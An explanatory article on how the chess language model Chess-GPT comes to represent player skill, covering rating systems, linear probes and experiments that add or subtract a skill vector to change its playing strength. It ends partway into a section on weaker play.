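# How chess language models estimate player skill, and how their playing strength can be raised or lowered

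## Ratings, game transcripts, and why a move predictor would estimate skill

A chess language model is a neural network trained on written records of chess games to predict what comes next in a record, much as a text model predicts the next word of a sentence. It is not given the rules of chess or a picture of the board, and it is not rewarded for winning. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models, called Chess-GPT, and found that their internal activity carries an estimate of the players' skill. Adding a suitable vector to that activity made the models win more games, and subtracting it made them win fewer.

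A user can also set a chess model's strength by writing a rating into the text that the model reads, or a developer can train the model with the rating as a separate input. All of these methods use the chess rating, either as an input or to measure the result.

### What a rating measures

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed the system so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Write d for a player's rating minus the opponent's. The player's expected score in one game is

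E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win worth 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. For a player 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76.

The formula can also be solved for the rating difference: d = −400 × log10(1/E − 1). Suppose a newcomer scores 64 points in 100 games against an opponent rated 1300. Then 1/0.64 − 1 is 0.5625, its logarithm is about −0.25, and d is about 100, so the newcomer performed at about 1400. The official tables of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), give a difference of 102 for the same score because they follow a slightly different curve.

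A player's expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing, so it is usually higher than the chance of winning. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) analysed 7.7 million tournament games. Where the two ratings averaged about 2400 and White was about 200 points ahead, White won 69.3%, drew 17.3% and lost 13.4%, for a score of 78%. (The formula gives 76%, but it leaves out the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 36 rating points at this level.) Draws become more common as players get stronger, rising from 22% of games at an average rating of 1800 to 40% at 2400, so the same score can come from different numbers of wins. Karvonen's "win rates" for Chess-GPT also count each draw as half a win.

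Ratings depend only on results, not on the moves played. After each game, FIDE changes the rating of most established players below 2400 by 20 times the difference between their actual and expected scores, so a player who loses to someone rated 200 points lower drops about 15 points. A language model that estimates skill has to do so from the moves of a single game, without the players' earlier results.

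The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 300 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players who earned it, and even within that pool the scale can change. In March 2024 FIDE compressed its ratings so that results would again match its tables. Under the conversion rule Milvang gives, a player rated 1000 moved to 1400, while a player rated 2000 kept the same rating.

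Chess-GPT's human games come from Lichess, a free chess site with its own player pool and its own rating system, Glicko-2. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, criticizes Elo's method for treating all ratings as equally precise. Glicko-2 adds a measure of uncertainty to each rating and allows larger rating changes when a player's results become erratic. According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, new players start at 1500, the median stays close to 1500, and ratings are often higher than those of FIDE or Chess.com. Karvonen, in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, puts the average on Chess.com at around 800 and reports a common belief that Lichess ratings are a few hundred points higher than those on other sites. Lichess warns against converting directly between systems. Research papers usually call Lichess ratings "Elo"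 even though they are Glicko-2 ratings.

### Game transcripts and next-character prediction

Most chess software stores games in Portable Game Notation, or PGN, a plain-text format. Lichess publishes an archive of 7.9 billion standard rated games in PGN, with a sample record that begins, after some trimming, like this:

```
[White "Abbot"]
[Black "Costello"]
[Result "0-1"]
[WhiteElo "2100"]
[BlackElo "2000"]

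1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 e6 4. c3 b5
```

The bracketed lines are headers. Below them, each numbered turn lists White's move and then Black's. A capital letter shows which piece moves (N for knight, B for bishop, no letter for a pawn), and the rest gives the square it moves to.

Chess-GPT's input is a game's moves in the form `1.e4 c5 2.Nf3`, without the players' names or ratings. The model reads this text one character at a time, using a vocabulary of 32 characters. The players' strength is therefore a latent variable, a quantity that affects the data but does not appear in it.

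At every position in the string, the network assigns a probability to each possible next character. Given `1.e4 c5 2.N`, a legal move has to continue with a, c, e, f or h, since those are the columns White's knights can reach. The probability of the whole move Nf3 is the product of the probabilities of N, f and 3, each given the characters before it. During training, the loss for each character is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the character that actually followed. The loss is 0.22 if that probability was 80%, and 0.69 if it was 50%. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over millions of games.

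The loss depends on how well the network predicts the move that was played, regardless of whether that move was good. If a player left a queen where the opponent could capture it, the best prediction is the move that player made. A network that always predicted the strongest move would do badly on games between ordinary players, who often choose weaker moves.

### Why an estimate of skill improves the prediction

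Strong and weak players make different moves in the same position. A predictor that does not know which sort of player it is dealing with should average over the possibilities:

P(next move | game) = Σ over skill levels of P(next move | game, skill) × P(skill | game)

The first factor is how often players of a given level would choose the move in this position. The second is the probability that these players are of that level, given their moves so far. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sum for language in general, with hidden "concepts" such as topic in place of skill. It assumes that the next word depends on the context only through these concepts. Chess fits this assumption if the concepts include the position on the board as well as the players' level.

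A small example shows the sum at work. Let half of all players be strong and half weak, and let strong players find a sound move 80% of the time and weak players 50%. Before anyone has moved, the predicted chance of a sound move is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 65%. Now the player blunders. Strong players do that 20% of the time and weak players 50%, so by Bayes' rule the chance that this player is strong falls to

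0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 29%.

The predicted chance that the next move is sound becomes 0.29 × 0.8 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 59%. More moves sharpen the estimate:

| Moves seen so far | Chance the player is strong | Chance the next move is sound |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 65% |
| 1 sound | 62% | 68% |
| 1 blunder | 29% | 59% |
| 8 sound, 2 blunders | 87% | 76% |
| 5 sound, 5 blunders | 10% | 53% |

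Each sound move multiplies the odds of "strong" by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each blunder multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. On a natural logarithmic scale, the estimate becomes a running total that rises by 0.47 for each sound move and falls by 0.92 for each blunder, which a network can easily compute.

The benefit is modest. In this example, a predictor that always answers 65% has an average loss of 0.647 per move, while one that is given each player's group averages 0.597, about 8% less. A predictor that has to infer the group from the moves falls between the two and gets closer to the lower figure as the game goes on. The reduction is consistent over millions of games, so training favours whatever internal mechanisms produce it.

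In real games, the opponent's moves also carry information. Sites use ratings to pair players of similar strength, so a blunder by Black is weak evidence about White's skill. Good players also sometimes play badly. In the Lichess sample, White has a rating of 2100 but makes two moves in thirteen that the annotations mark as blunders, one with 14 seconds left on the clock and the other with 2. Chess-GPT's input doesn't include clock times, so the model cannot tell a weak player from a strong one in a hurry, though the difference hardly matters for predicting the next move. Training probably rewards estimating how well the players are playing in the current game more than estimating their ratings.

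The argument is also about an ideal predictor. A trained network may fall short of that, or it may get the same benefit from many separate rules, such as predicting that a player who has blundered away a piece will do so again, without representing skill as a single quantity. Finding out which requires looking inside the network.

### The residual stream, probes and steering

Chess-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. For each character of text, it keeps a list of 512 numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer uses the list to compute an update, then adds that update to the list. This running list is called the residual stream, and its values on a given input are called activations. After the last layer, the network converts the list into probabilities for the next character.

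A linear probe tests whether a property can be predicted from a weighted sum of the network's activations. The researcher collects activations from many games with known ratings and fits one weight per activation, so that the sum predicts the rating or separates strong players from weak ones. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network. The probe is kept simple because a more powerful one might compute the answer itself from raw information about the moves.

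If a residual stream had only three numbers, x = (2, 1, −1), and a probe had weights w = (0.5, −1, 1), the weighted sum would be 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1. If this sum is the logarithm of the odds that the player is strong, the probability is about 27%.

Steering changes the activations while the network runs. Karvonen writes it as x' = x + αp, where p is a vector and α sets the size and sign of the push. With p equal to the probe's weights and α = 1, the example becomes x' = (2.5, 0, 0). The probe's sum rises to 1.25 and its reading to 78%. With α = −1 the reading drops to about 4%. These shifts are pure arithmetic, as adding a probe's own weights always raises its output, and they would occur even if the network made no use of the property. The test is whether the moves change. (For chess skill, a vector built from the average activations in strong and weak games turned out to work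 better than the probe's weights.)

There is reason to expect a network to store its estimate in a form that such simple tools can reach. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on artificial sequences from sources with a few hidden states. They knew the source exactly, so they could calculate for every input the correct probabilities of the hidden states, which they call the belief state. The rule for updating it is

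η' = ηT / (ηT1)

where η is the current list of probabilities, the matrix T holds the chances of emitting the symbol just seen while moving between hidden states, and 1 is a column of ones that makes the result sum to one. The chess example is a simple case of this rule. Skill does not change during the game, T for a blunder has 0.2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.29, 0.71).

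For one source with three hidden states, the correct belief states form an intricate fractal when plotted. Shai and colleagues recovered that fractal with a linear regression from the network's 64 activations. The regression still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but it failed when they shuffled which belief state went with which input. The fractal emerged gradually during training. With another source, many different belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The network still represented them separately, though Shai and colleagues had to combine activations from all layers to see this. A transformer trained only to predict the next symbol can therefore carry a running estimate of the source's hidden state, including detail that the next prediction does not need. These were small networks trained on sources with a handful of states,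 so the result makes a skill estimate in a chess model plausible but does not establish it.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the activations that feed the final prediction are approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the probabilities of the hidden concepts given the context. Evidence about skill adds up move by move on the same logarithmic scale. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) starts from a related setup, in which a sentence reveals some hidden yes-or-no concepts and leaves others uncertain. Liu and colleagues' assumptions fit chess skill poorly. They require the network to predict perfectly, and the context and next word together to determine the hidden concepts almost completely. After one blunder there is still a 29% chance that the player is strong, and neighbouring rating levels stay hard to tell apart even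 late in a game. I would treat the theorem only as a reason to try linear tools first.

### Readable, stored as a direction, used

It is easy to slide between three claims about skill in a chess model, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that skill can be read from the activations. A probe shows this if it predicts skill better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations also retain some information about the moves. Karvonen says in the blog post that the probe may have found a feature that only correlates with skill. Choice of opening would be one such feature if stronger players favour certain openings.

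A stronger claim is that the model stores skill as a fixed direction in the space of its activations, so that moving in that direction corresponds to stronger play in any game. A model can contain information about skill without storing it this way. In earlier work that Karvonen builds on, Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and could recover the board only with non-linear probes. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation in the same network by labelling the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A linear probe can therefore fail because it was trained to predict the wrong variable, even when the network has a linear representation of the board.

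Neither claim implies that the model uses the estimate when it chooses a move. In the three-number example, if the later layers multiplied the third number by zero, a probe could still read skill from it, but changing it would not affect the moves. Testing whether the model uses the estimate requires an intervention that changes the stored quantity, leaves the text of the game alone, and checks whether play gets stronger or weaker as predicted. Stronger play is better evidence than weaker play because it is much harder to cause by accident. Adding a large enough vector can break a network whatever the vector represents, and Karvonen found that excessive interventions produced illegal moves and random characters.

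## Reading the players' rating from Chess-GPT's activations

Karvonen first tried to read player skill from Chess-GPT's activations, and later tried to change how the model played. A linear probe told strong players from weak ones about 90% of the time, although the model had never received a rating. Leaving out the players in the middle made the test easier, and the same kind of probe gets about 70% from an untrained network. The gap is still large enough to show that training made skill easier to read.

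### The two models

Chess-GPT comes in two sizes, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both accept at most 1,023 characters of input, which is enough for about 92 turns. Each layer has eight attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier characters to the current one.

Karvonen trained both models on the same 16 million Lichess games, or 6.5 billion characters. Li and colleagues had earlier got poor results from an Othello model trained on 132,921 human games, which Karvonen suspected were too few. Training ran for 600,000 steps of 100 text blocks each, or about 61 billion characters, so each model went through the collection roughly nine times. The smaller model took 72 hours on one consumer graphics card and the larger took 38 hours on four.

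The trained models make legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. Against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which plays at about 1300 Elo, the smaller model scored 46% and the larger 64%. By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to ratings of about 1270 and 1400. In a sample of 100 games, each one differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the models were not replaying stored games.

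### How the rating probe works

The probe reads the activations at one kind of character, the full stop after a move number. At `26.`, for example, Chess-GPT has processed 25 full turns and is about to predict the first character of White's next move. The probe takes the 512 numbers in the residual stream at that point and multiplies them by a table of weights with 512 rows and 2 columns. As Karvonen's follow-up post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, explains, this gives one score for "low skill" and one for "high skill". A standard function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

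P(high) = e^(s_high) / (e^(s_high) + e^(s_low)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_high − s_low)))

If the scores are 1.8 for high and 0.4 for low, the difference is 1.4 and the probability of high skill is 80%. The probability depends only on this difference, so the two columns are equivalent to a single weighted sum of the activations, like the one in the three-number example above.

The correct answer for each game comes from White's rating in the game's header. Karvonen fitted a separate probe for each layer on 10,000 games and tested it on another 10,000, none of them in the model's training data. Each probe has only 1,024 weights, so it has little capacity to memorize individual games.

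Karvonen used positions from turns 25 to 35, reasoning that a player's level would be hard to judge any earlier. Because of this choice, the published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, drops every game shorter than 365 characters, about half of them, and cuts the rest to that length. It then drops roughly the quarter of the remaining games with the fewest moves, leaving about three in eight of the original games. Games that ended in an early checkmate or resignation are missing, so the probe's accuracy applies to long games and might be different for short ones.

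### From estimating ratings to sorting players

Karvonen first gave the probe a harder task, predicting White's rating as a number. Its estimates were off by 150 points on average. This was less impressive than it looked, because the same test on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights gave an average error of 215.

The two errors are close because most games in the data fall between 1550 and 1900, so a probe with no information about skill can stay fairly close by always predicting a rating in the middle. It is also hard to tell a 1700 player from a 1900 player. By the Elo formula, the weaker player is still expected to score 24% against the stronger, and each player makes only a few dozen moves in a game.

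Karvonen therefore replaced the regression with a classifier that separated players rated below 1550 from those above 2050, leaving out everyone in between. A player rated 500 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 5%. At the best layer of each network, the probe was right for 90.5% of positions with the 16-layer model and 88.6% with the 8-layer model, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% for untrained networks of the same sizes. Karvonen's first write-up used slightly different cut-offs, 1516 and 2029, and reported 89% for Chess-GPT and 66% for an untrained network.

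The code sorts the games by White's rating into six groups of equal size and keeps only the lowest and the highest. Each class therefore holds about half of the remaining games. Blind guessing scores about 50%, and a probe could not reach 90% by always answering "weak".

Leaving out the middle four groups does make the probe look more accurate, and we can roughly estimate by how much if we assume that ratings follow a bell curve. One player in six would then be more than 0.97 standard deviations below the average, and one in six would be more than 0.97 above it. If 1550 and 2050 mark these points, the standard deviation is 250/0.97, or about 258 rating points. Always guessing the average rating would give a mean error of 0.8 × 258, or about 206, so the untrained network's error of 215 is no better than a constant guess.

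If the probe's errors also follow a bell curve, a probe that sorts 90.5% of the outer groups correctly must have a correlation of about 0.68 with the true ratings. Its mean error over all players should then be 206 × √(1 − 0.68²), or about 150 points, which is the error that Karvonen measured. With the same correlation, if the probe had to sort every player into the upper or lower half, it would be right only about 74% of the time.

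| Network | Outer groups only (measured) | All players, split in half (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 90.5% | about 74% |
| 8 layers, trained | 88.6% | about 73% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 69.3% | about 60% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 70.2% | about 61% |

So the two-class test did not uncover a better estimate than the regression had. It measured about the same amount of information on players who are easier to tell apart. The trained models remain well ahead of the untrained ones on either measure, but a reader who takes 90% to mean that Chess-GPT can place an ordinary player will be badly misled. (Most ordinary players are in the groups that the test left out.)

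### Skill and the board, layer by layer

Karvonen also trained probes to read the position on the board. Each of the 64 squares has its own probe, which classifies the square as one of 13 things: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. The best board probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer model. At 99.6%, the 64 probes together get about one square wrong in every four positions.

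Untrained networks scored about 75% on the same task. A score this high is possible without training because many squares are empty and some pieces rarely move. For another character-level chess model, whose model card is titled *chessLLM*, always guessing the most common class is right for 64.5% of squares.

The board is also an easier target than skill in that the moves determine it completely, so a perfect probe would score 100%. Nobody can work out a player's exact rating from the moves of one game, and the best possible score for a skill probe is unknown. The skill probe's 90.5% therefore doesn't mean that Chess-GPT is worse at estimating skill than at tracking the board.

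The two kinds of information build up differently as the text passes through the network. An automatic test in *chess_llm_interpretability* lists the accuracies to expect at each layer of the 8-layer model after a short training run, with an allowance of 3 percentage points either way:

| Layer | Strong or weak player | Squares of the board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 66.3% | 74.6% |
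| 3 | 64.1% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| 7 | 87.6% | 97.8% |
| 8 | 87.8% | 96.1% |

Probes on the first three layers predict skill and the board no better in the trained model than in an untrained one. The skill score then jumps at layer 5, before the board score peaks at layer 6, and keeps rising afterwards. In the 16-layer model, the board probe does not reach comparable accuracy until layer 12, and the skill score again peaks at the last layer. The larger model thus takes twice as many layers to compute the board, although it has the capacity to do so sooner.

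Karvonen suggests from this pattern that the network estimates skill while it works out the board and a range of possible moves, and that the estimate affects the choice of move in the final layers. The timing fits this account because whether a move was a blunder depends on the position, so a good estimate of skill should need at least a partial picture of the board. Attention heads can then collect evidence about earlier moves from earlier points in the text, which takes further layers.

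A peak at the last layer could also occur without the network having a separate estimate of skill. The activations there serve only to predict the next character. If the model predicts a strong move in one game and a weak one in another, a probe might detect the predicted move and classify the player's level from it. The 82% at layer 5 is harder to explain this way, since three more layers follow, but the model may already be computing candidate moves by then.

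### What an untrained network reveals

A probe can get 70% from an untrained network because the activations still carry traces of the text.

One such trace is the length of the game text so far. A transformer of this kind adds a vector to each character to mark its place in the string, and these vectors differ from place to place even when the weights are random. Captures and checks take extra characters. For example, `12.Nf3 Nc6` has 10 characters, while `12.Nxf3+ Nxc6` has 13. The place of the full stop at the start of turn 26 therefore roughly indicates how many captures and checks there have been. If strong and weak players differ in that number, the probe can use it. The probe cannot use the length of the whole game, because the network processes the text from left to right, without access to later moves.

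An untrained network's activations probably also reflect the mix of characters in the text. Attention heads with random weights tend to spread their attention over many earlier characters, so an activation contains a rough count of the characters so far, including those that mark captures, castling and queen moves. The opening contributes to this count, so some information about the choice of opening probably survives too. Later layers combine this information in more ways, which might explain why the skill probes on untrained networks improved with depth, a result Karvonen found peculiar and left unexplained. These explanations are inferred from the architecture, and testing them would require probes trained only on the length and the character counts.

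Comparing the trained model with an untrained one controls reasonably well for these crude traces, but not for everything the trained model can represent without judging anyone's skill. Chess-GPT tracks the board, so its activations contain much better information than the untrained model's about the opening, the pawn structure, the pieces left and whether each king has castled. If strong and weak players tend to reach different kinds of positions, a probe could separate them by position alone, and it would then have found one of the correlated features that Karvonen warned about.

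A stricter baseline would be a linear probe trained to predict White's class from the true board, encoded as 64 × 13 = 832 yes-or-no values. If that probe also scored about 90%, the result from Chess-GPT would add little to what the board probes had already shown. If it scored 75%, Chess-GPT's activations would have to contain information beyond the board position, such as a record of how good the earlier moves were. Comparing strong and weak players who had chosen the same opening would also help. Karvonen's paper compares the skill probe only with untrained networks, so it does not show which of these explanations is right.

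The probe placed 99.4% of games that began with 20 random moves in the low-skill class. This would happen if the probe judged the quality of moves, but also if it reacted to unusual openings, so the result does not settle the matter either.

A smaller concern is that the code splits games at random into training and test sets, so the same player can appear in both. A regular player might then be recognizable from an unusual favourite opening. This probably accounts for little of the gap between the trained and untrained networks, because a linear probe is poorly suited to memorizing thousands of players and the untrained networks had the same chance to benefit.

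### White's skill or the level of the game

The skill probe's labels use only White's rating, although the code in *chess_llm_interpretability* also sorts the games by Black's. A high score may not show that Chess-GPT estimates White's strength in particular, or that it keeps a separate estimate for Black.

The probe's accuracy doesn't show that it measures White's skill in particular, because opponents are usually close in strength. If White and Black always had the same rating, a probe could identify White's rating class from Black's moves or from the average quality of all the moves. Real opponents are not matched that exactly, but the two classes are 500 points apart, so a typical gap between opponents would seldom make such a probe misclassify White.

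The strength of the player about to move matters most for predicting the next move, so an ideal predictor would keep a separate skill estimate for each player. It could track these estimates as White's and Black's, or as those of the player to move and the opponent. The board probes give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. In the first write-up, Karvonen got 99.2% accuracy by fitting the probe only at points where White was about to move, so that "White" and "mine" meant the same thing. A probe for white and black pieces fitted at every move reached only 86%. Chess-GPT seems to represent the board from the point of view of the player to move, and it might do the same with skill.

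Since the rating probe also reads only points where White is about to move, it cannot distinguish White's level from the level of the player to move or the level of the game as a whole. To separate these, one could test the probe on games between a player rated below 1550 and one rated above 2050, and check whether its output follows White's rating, Black's rating or the average of the two. One could also fit a probe to the difference between the players' ratings. If it did clearly better on Chess-GPT than on an untrained network, Chess-GPT would have to carry some information about each player separately.

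### Networks trained to estimate ratings

Chess-GPT learns to estimate skill as a by-product of predicting moves. Other researchers have trained networks to estimate ratings directly, which gives some idea of how much a single game reveals about a player's skill. Early attempts relied on hand-designed features. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, instead gave a network the position after each move and the players' clock times.

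Their network has two parts. The first is a small convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, that detects patterns on the board. It receives each position as 12 grids, one for each kind of piece in each colour. The second is an LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. It combines the board patterns with the clock times to estimate both players' ratings after every move.

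Omori and Tadepalli collected 1.2 million Lichess games from April 2021 to July 2024, trained a network on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Unlike Karvonen, they estimated both players' ratings. They withheld each player's rating when estimating the other's, because the network could otherwise have output a number close to the one it was given. In their training data, the higher-rated player won only 53% of the time. They caution that the ratings may therefore be unreliable, but a figure near 50% is also expected when a site pairs players of nearly equal strength.

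In one of Omori and Tadepalli's examples, from a very fast game, the estimate of White's rating fell from 1255 to 1241 after White moved a knight to a square where a bishop could take it. White's actual rating was 1224. The network did much worse on a game between players rated 2922 and 3163, estimating their ratings at 1459 and 1460, close to the average of its training data. Omori and Tadepalli point out that this data included few players that strong. Karvonen's two-class probe could not reveal this sort of failure, because its upper class covers every rating above 2050.

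On average, the network missed by 182 points with clock times and 239 without them. The errors vary with the speed of the game:

| Type of game | Moves and clock times | Moves only | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 182 | 239 | 346 |
| Ultrabullet (fastest) | 186 | 269 | 250 |
| Bullet | 182 | 274 | 340 |
| Blitz | 183 | 244 | 378 |
| Rapid | 182 | 207 | 305 |
| Classical (slowest) | 151 | 185 | 246 |

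Clock times help most in fast games, where even strong players make many mistakes. In ultrabullet, predictions from the moves alone were less accurate than guessing the average rating. Chess-GPT receives no clock times, so the moves-only column is the fair comparison.

Karvonen's probe had an error of 150, against 239 for a network built for the purpose, but this does not show that the probe is better, because the error also depends on how spread out the players' ratings are. In the table, the network using the moves alone had a smaller error in classical games (185) than in blitz (244). But ratings in classical games are closer together, so guessing the average also works better there. Compared with guessing the average, using the moves reduced the error by 25% in classical and 35% in blitz, so by this measure the moves helped more in blitz, despite the larger error.

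The same problem affects the comparison with Chess-GPT. The ratings in Karvonen's games have a standard deviation of perhaps 258 points, by the calculation above, while Omori and Tadepalli report 366 for theirs. Compared with guessing the average, Karvonen's probe reduces the error by about 27%, from 206 to 150, and Omori and Tadepalli's network reduces it by 31% using the moves alone, from 346 to 239. These reductions are close even though Karvonen used a linear probe, fitted on 10,000 games to a model that had never received a rating.

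Even the percentages are only a rough guide. The squared errors that Omori and Tadepalli report for guessing the average imply a standard deviation of 428 points, not 366, so their baseline may be too weak and their 31% too high. Percentages also tend to look better when ratings are widely spread, just as raw errors look better when the spread is narrow. For example, estimating a player's strength to within 200 points from a game's moves is much better than guessing the average when players range from 800 to 2800, but hardly better when they are all between 1600 and 1800.

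The games also differ, because Karvonen's probe reads only turns 25 to 35 of long games, while the other network was tested on games of every length. To find out which estimate is better, someone would have to run both on the same games and include players with mid-range ratings.

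## Adding and subtracting a skill vector in ordinary games

A probe can read skill from Chess-GPT's activations even if the model doesn't use skill to pick its moves. To test whether it does, Karvonen changed the activations during play and recorded the model's results against Stockfish. In games from the normal starting position, adding a skill vector raised the 16-layer model's score from 69.6% to 72.3%, a gain of about 23 rating points. Subtracting one cut the score to 11.9%, a loss of about 490 points. For the reason given earlier, the loss is weaker evidence than the gain that the model uses skill.

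### Two ways to build the vector

The probe-derived vector is the difference between the rating probe's two columns of weights, high-skill minus low-skill. It has 512 numbers, the same length as the residual stream. Karvonen also tried adding only the high-skill column or subtracting only the low-skill one. Either worked, but using the difference worked best.

The contrastive vector is computed directly from the model's activations, without a probe. Karvonen ran 2,000 games by high-rated players and 2,000 by low-rated players through the model, recorded the activations between turns 25 and 35, and averaged them within each group. The vector is the high-rated average minus the low-rated average. Averaging cancels most of the variation between individual games, such as where a particular knight stands, and leaves the differences between the groups. These include skill, but also features that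 may correlate with it, such as the choice of opening.

These two vectors can point in different directions, although Karvonen reasons in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* that a probe's weights should roughly line up with the activations they detect. Suppose one activation is higher by 2 on average in strong players' games, while a second has the same average in both groups. Suppose also that the two activations vary equally and tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to skill, with a correlation of 0.8. The difference between the averages is (2, 0), but the best linear probe has weights in the proportion 1 to −0.8, because subtracting the second activation cancels some of the shared noise in the first. Adding the probe's weights would therefore lower the second activation, even though it is no lower in strong players' games. This may be why contrastive vectors did better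 at raising Chess-GPT's strength.

### Layers, scale and the legal-move rule

Karvonen built a separate vector for each layer and added it to the residual stream after that layer using the formula given earlier, x' = x + αp, where α is the scale. The change can also be made permanent. The last step in each layer adds a fixed list of 512 numbers, called a bias, and adding αp to that list has exactly the same effect with no extra computation. For the stronger version of the 16-layer model, this changes 2,560 of the 50 million numbers.

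The vector comes from activations late in the game but is applied at every character from the first move onwards. Karvonen found that it worked at all stages of the game. More complicated methods, including gradient descent and vector projection, did no better than simple addition.

The most successful settings all used contrastive vectors:

| Model | Aim | Layers changed (counting from 1) | α |
|---|---|---|---|
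| 16 layers | stronger | 12–16 | 0.1 |
| 16 layers | weaker | 2–16 | −0.1 |
| 8 layers | stronger | 5–8 | 0.1 |
| 8 layers | weaker | 4–8 | −0.2 |

In the 8-layer model, the strengthening vector starts at layer 5, which is also where the rating probe's accuracy jumps.

A scale of 0.1 looks tiny, but it probably isn't. The script in *chess_llm_interpretability* sums the activations over all the recorded turns of a game and then divides by the number of games, without dividing by the number of turns. With about ten turns per game, the resulting vector is about ten times the average gap between strong and weak games, so α = 0.1 moves the activations by about one such gap. The residual stream also carries each addition forward, so the pushes at successive layers accumulate. (An option in the script called "cascade" allows for this by computing each layer's vector with the earlier vectors already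 in place, but the default is the simple version.)

Karvonen intervened more strongly to weaken play than to strengthen it, so the loss of 490 points and the gain of 23 are not directly comparable. In the 16-layer model, Karvonen subtracted the vector at fifteen layers but added it at only five. In the 8-layer model, subtraction covered one more layer than addition and used an α twice as large.

Karvonen required more than 98% of the steered models' moves to be legal. The 16-layer model could therefore make up to ten times as many illegal moves as it did without steering and still meet this requirement.

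### Results against Stockfish level 0

Each condition consisted of 5,000 games. Stockfish searched 100,000 positions per move, whereas in the earlier tests it had a fixed time. This change sped up the games and removed differences between processors. It may also explain why the unsteered models score higher here than the 64% and 46% reported above. Karvonen stopped each game after 90 turns, close to the models' input limit, and had Stockfish evaluate the position. A side ahead by more than the value of a pawn won, and any other position counted as a draw.

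The Elo formula converts the scores into ratings relative to Stockfish level 0:

| Model | Vector | Score | Relative rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | none | 69.6% | +144 | |
| 16 layers | added | 72.3% | +167 | +23 |
| 16 layers | subtracted | 11.9% | −348 | −492 |
| 8 layers | none | 49.6% | −3 | |
| 8 layers | added | 54.8% | +33 | +36 |
| 8 layers | subtracted | 5.5% | −494 | −491 |

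The losses are far too large to be chance, but the gains are smaller and need checking. If every game ended in a win or a loss, the standard error of a score p over n games would be √(p(1 − p)/n). For 69.6% over 5,000 games this is 0.65 percentage points, and for the difference between two such scores it is about 0.9. Draws make the true error a little smaller. The 16-layer model's gain of 2.7 percentage points is about three standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.5 percentage points, or roughly 8 to 39 rating points. The 8-layer model's gain of 5.2 percentage points is about five standard errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 22 to 50 rating points.

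Karvonen tried a range of layers and scales, though not exhaustively, and reported the best result for each configuration. These intervals don't account for that selection, because they are calculated as if the settings had been fixed in advance. If a model played 5,000 games with each of ten settings that had no effect, the best of the ten scores would still exceed the true score by about one percentage point on average. Luck of this kind could account for a good part of the 16-layer model's gain, but much less of the 8-layer model's.

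The paper leaves unclear whether Karvonen chose the settings in preliminary runs and then played 5,000 fresh games. If so, there would be no such inflation. The appendix also lists only one strengthening setting per model, although Karvonen tested the vector both in ordinary games and after random openings. If Karvonen chose the setting based on the games with random openings, another might work better in ordinary games.

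### Why the gain is small

Karvonen suggests that there was little room for improvement because the training games have an average rating of 1,690, which is above the models' own strength. On this account, Chess-GPT already predicts the moves of players who are better than it is, and raising its estimate of their skill cannot give it the chess ability it lacks.

This is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. The 1,690 is a Lichess rating, while the 16-layer model's rating of about 1,440 comes from adding 144 points to an estimate of 1,300 for Stockfish level 0, which is based on tests between engines. If Lichess ratings run a few hundred points high, as many players believe, most or all of the 250-point gap could disappear. The average rating also isn't a strict upper limit, since a model that always plays its likeliest move can be stronger than the individual players it learned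 from.

The explanation also implies that the 8-layer model should have less to gain than the 16-layer model, because it plays about 150 points worse and so is further below 1,690. Instead, it gained 36 points and the larger model gained 23. The 13-point difference has a standard error of about 10, so it could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the explanation.

Another possibility is that Chess-GPT already estimates skill as high in ordinary games, leaving the vector little to correct. Running the rating probe on the models' games against Stockfish would test this. Karvonen reports the probe's output for games with random openings, where the vector helped much more, but not for ordinary games.

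The vector may also improve some moves and spoil others. The paper gives only the best value, but plotting the score against α would help to tell these explanations apart. The score should rise and then level off over some range of α if ability is the limit, but start to fall soon after its peak if side effects are.

### Weaker play or a damaged model

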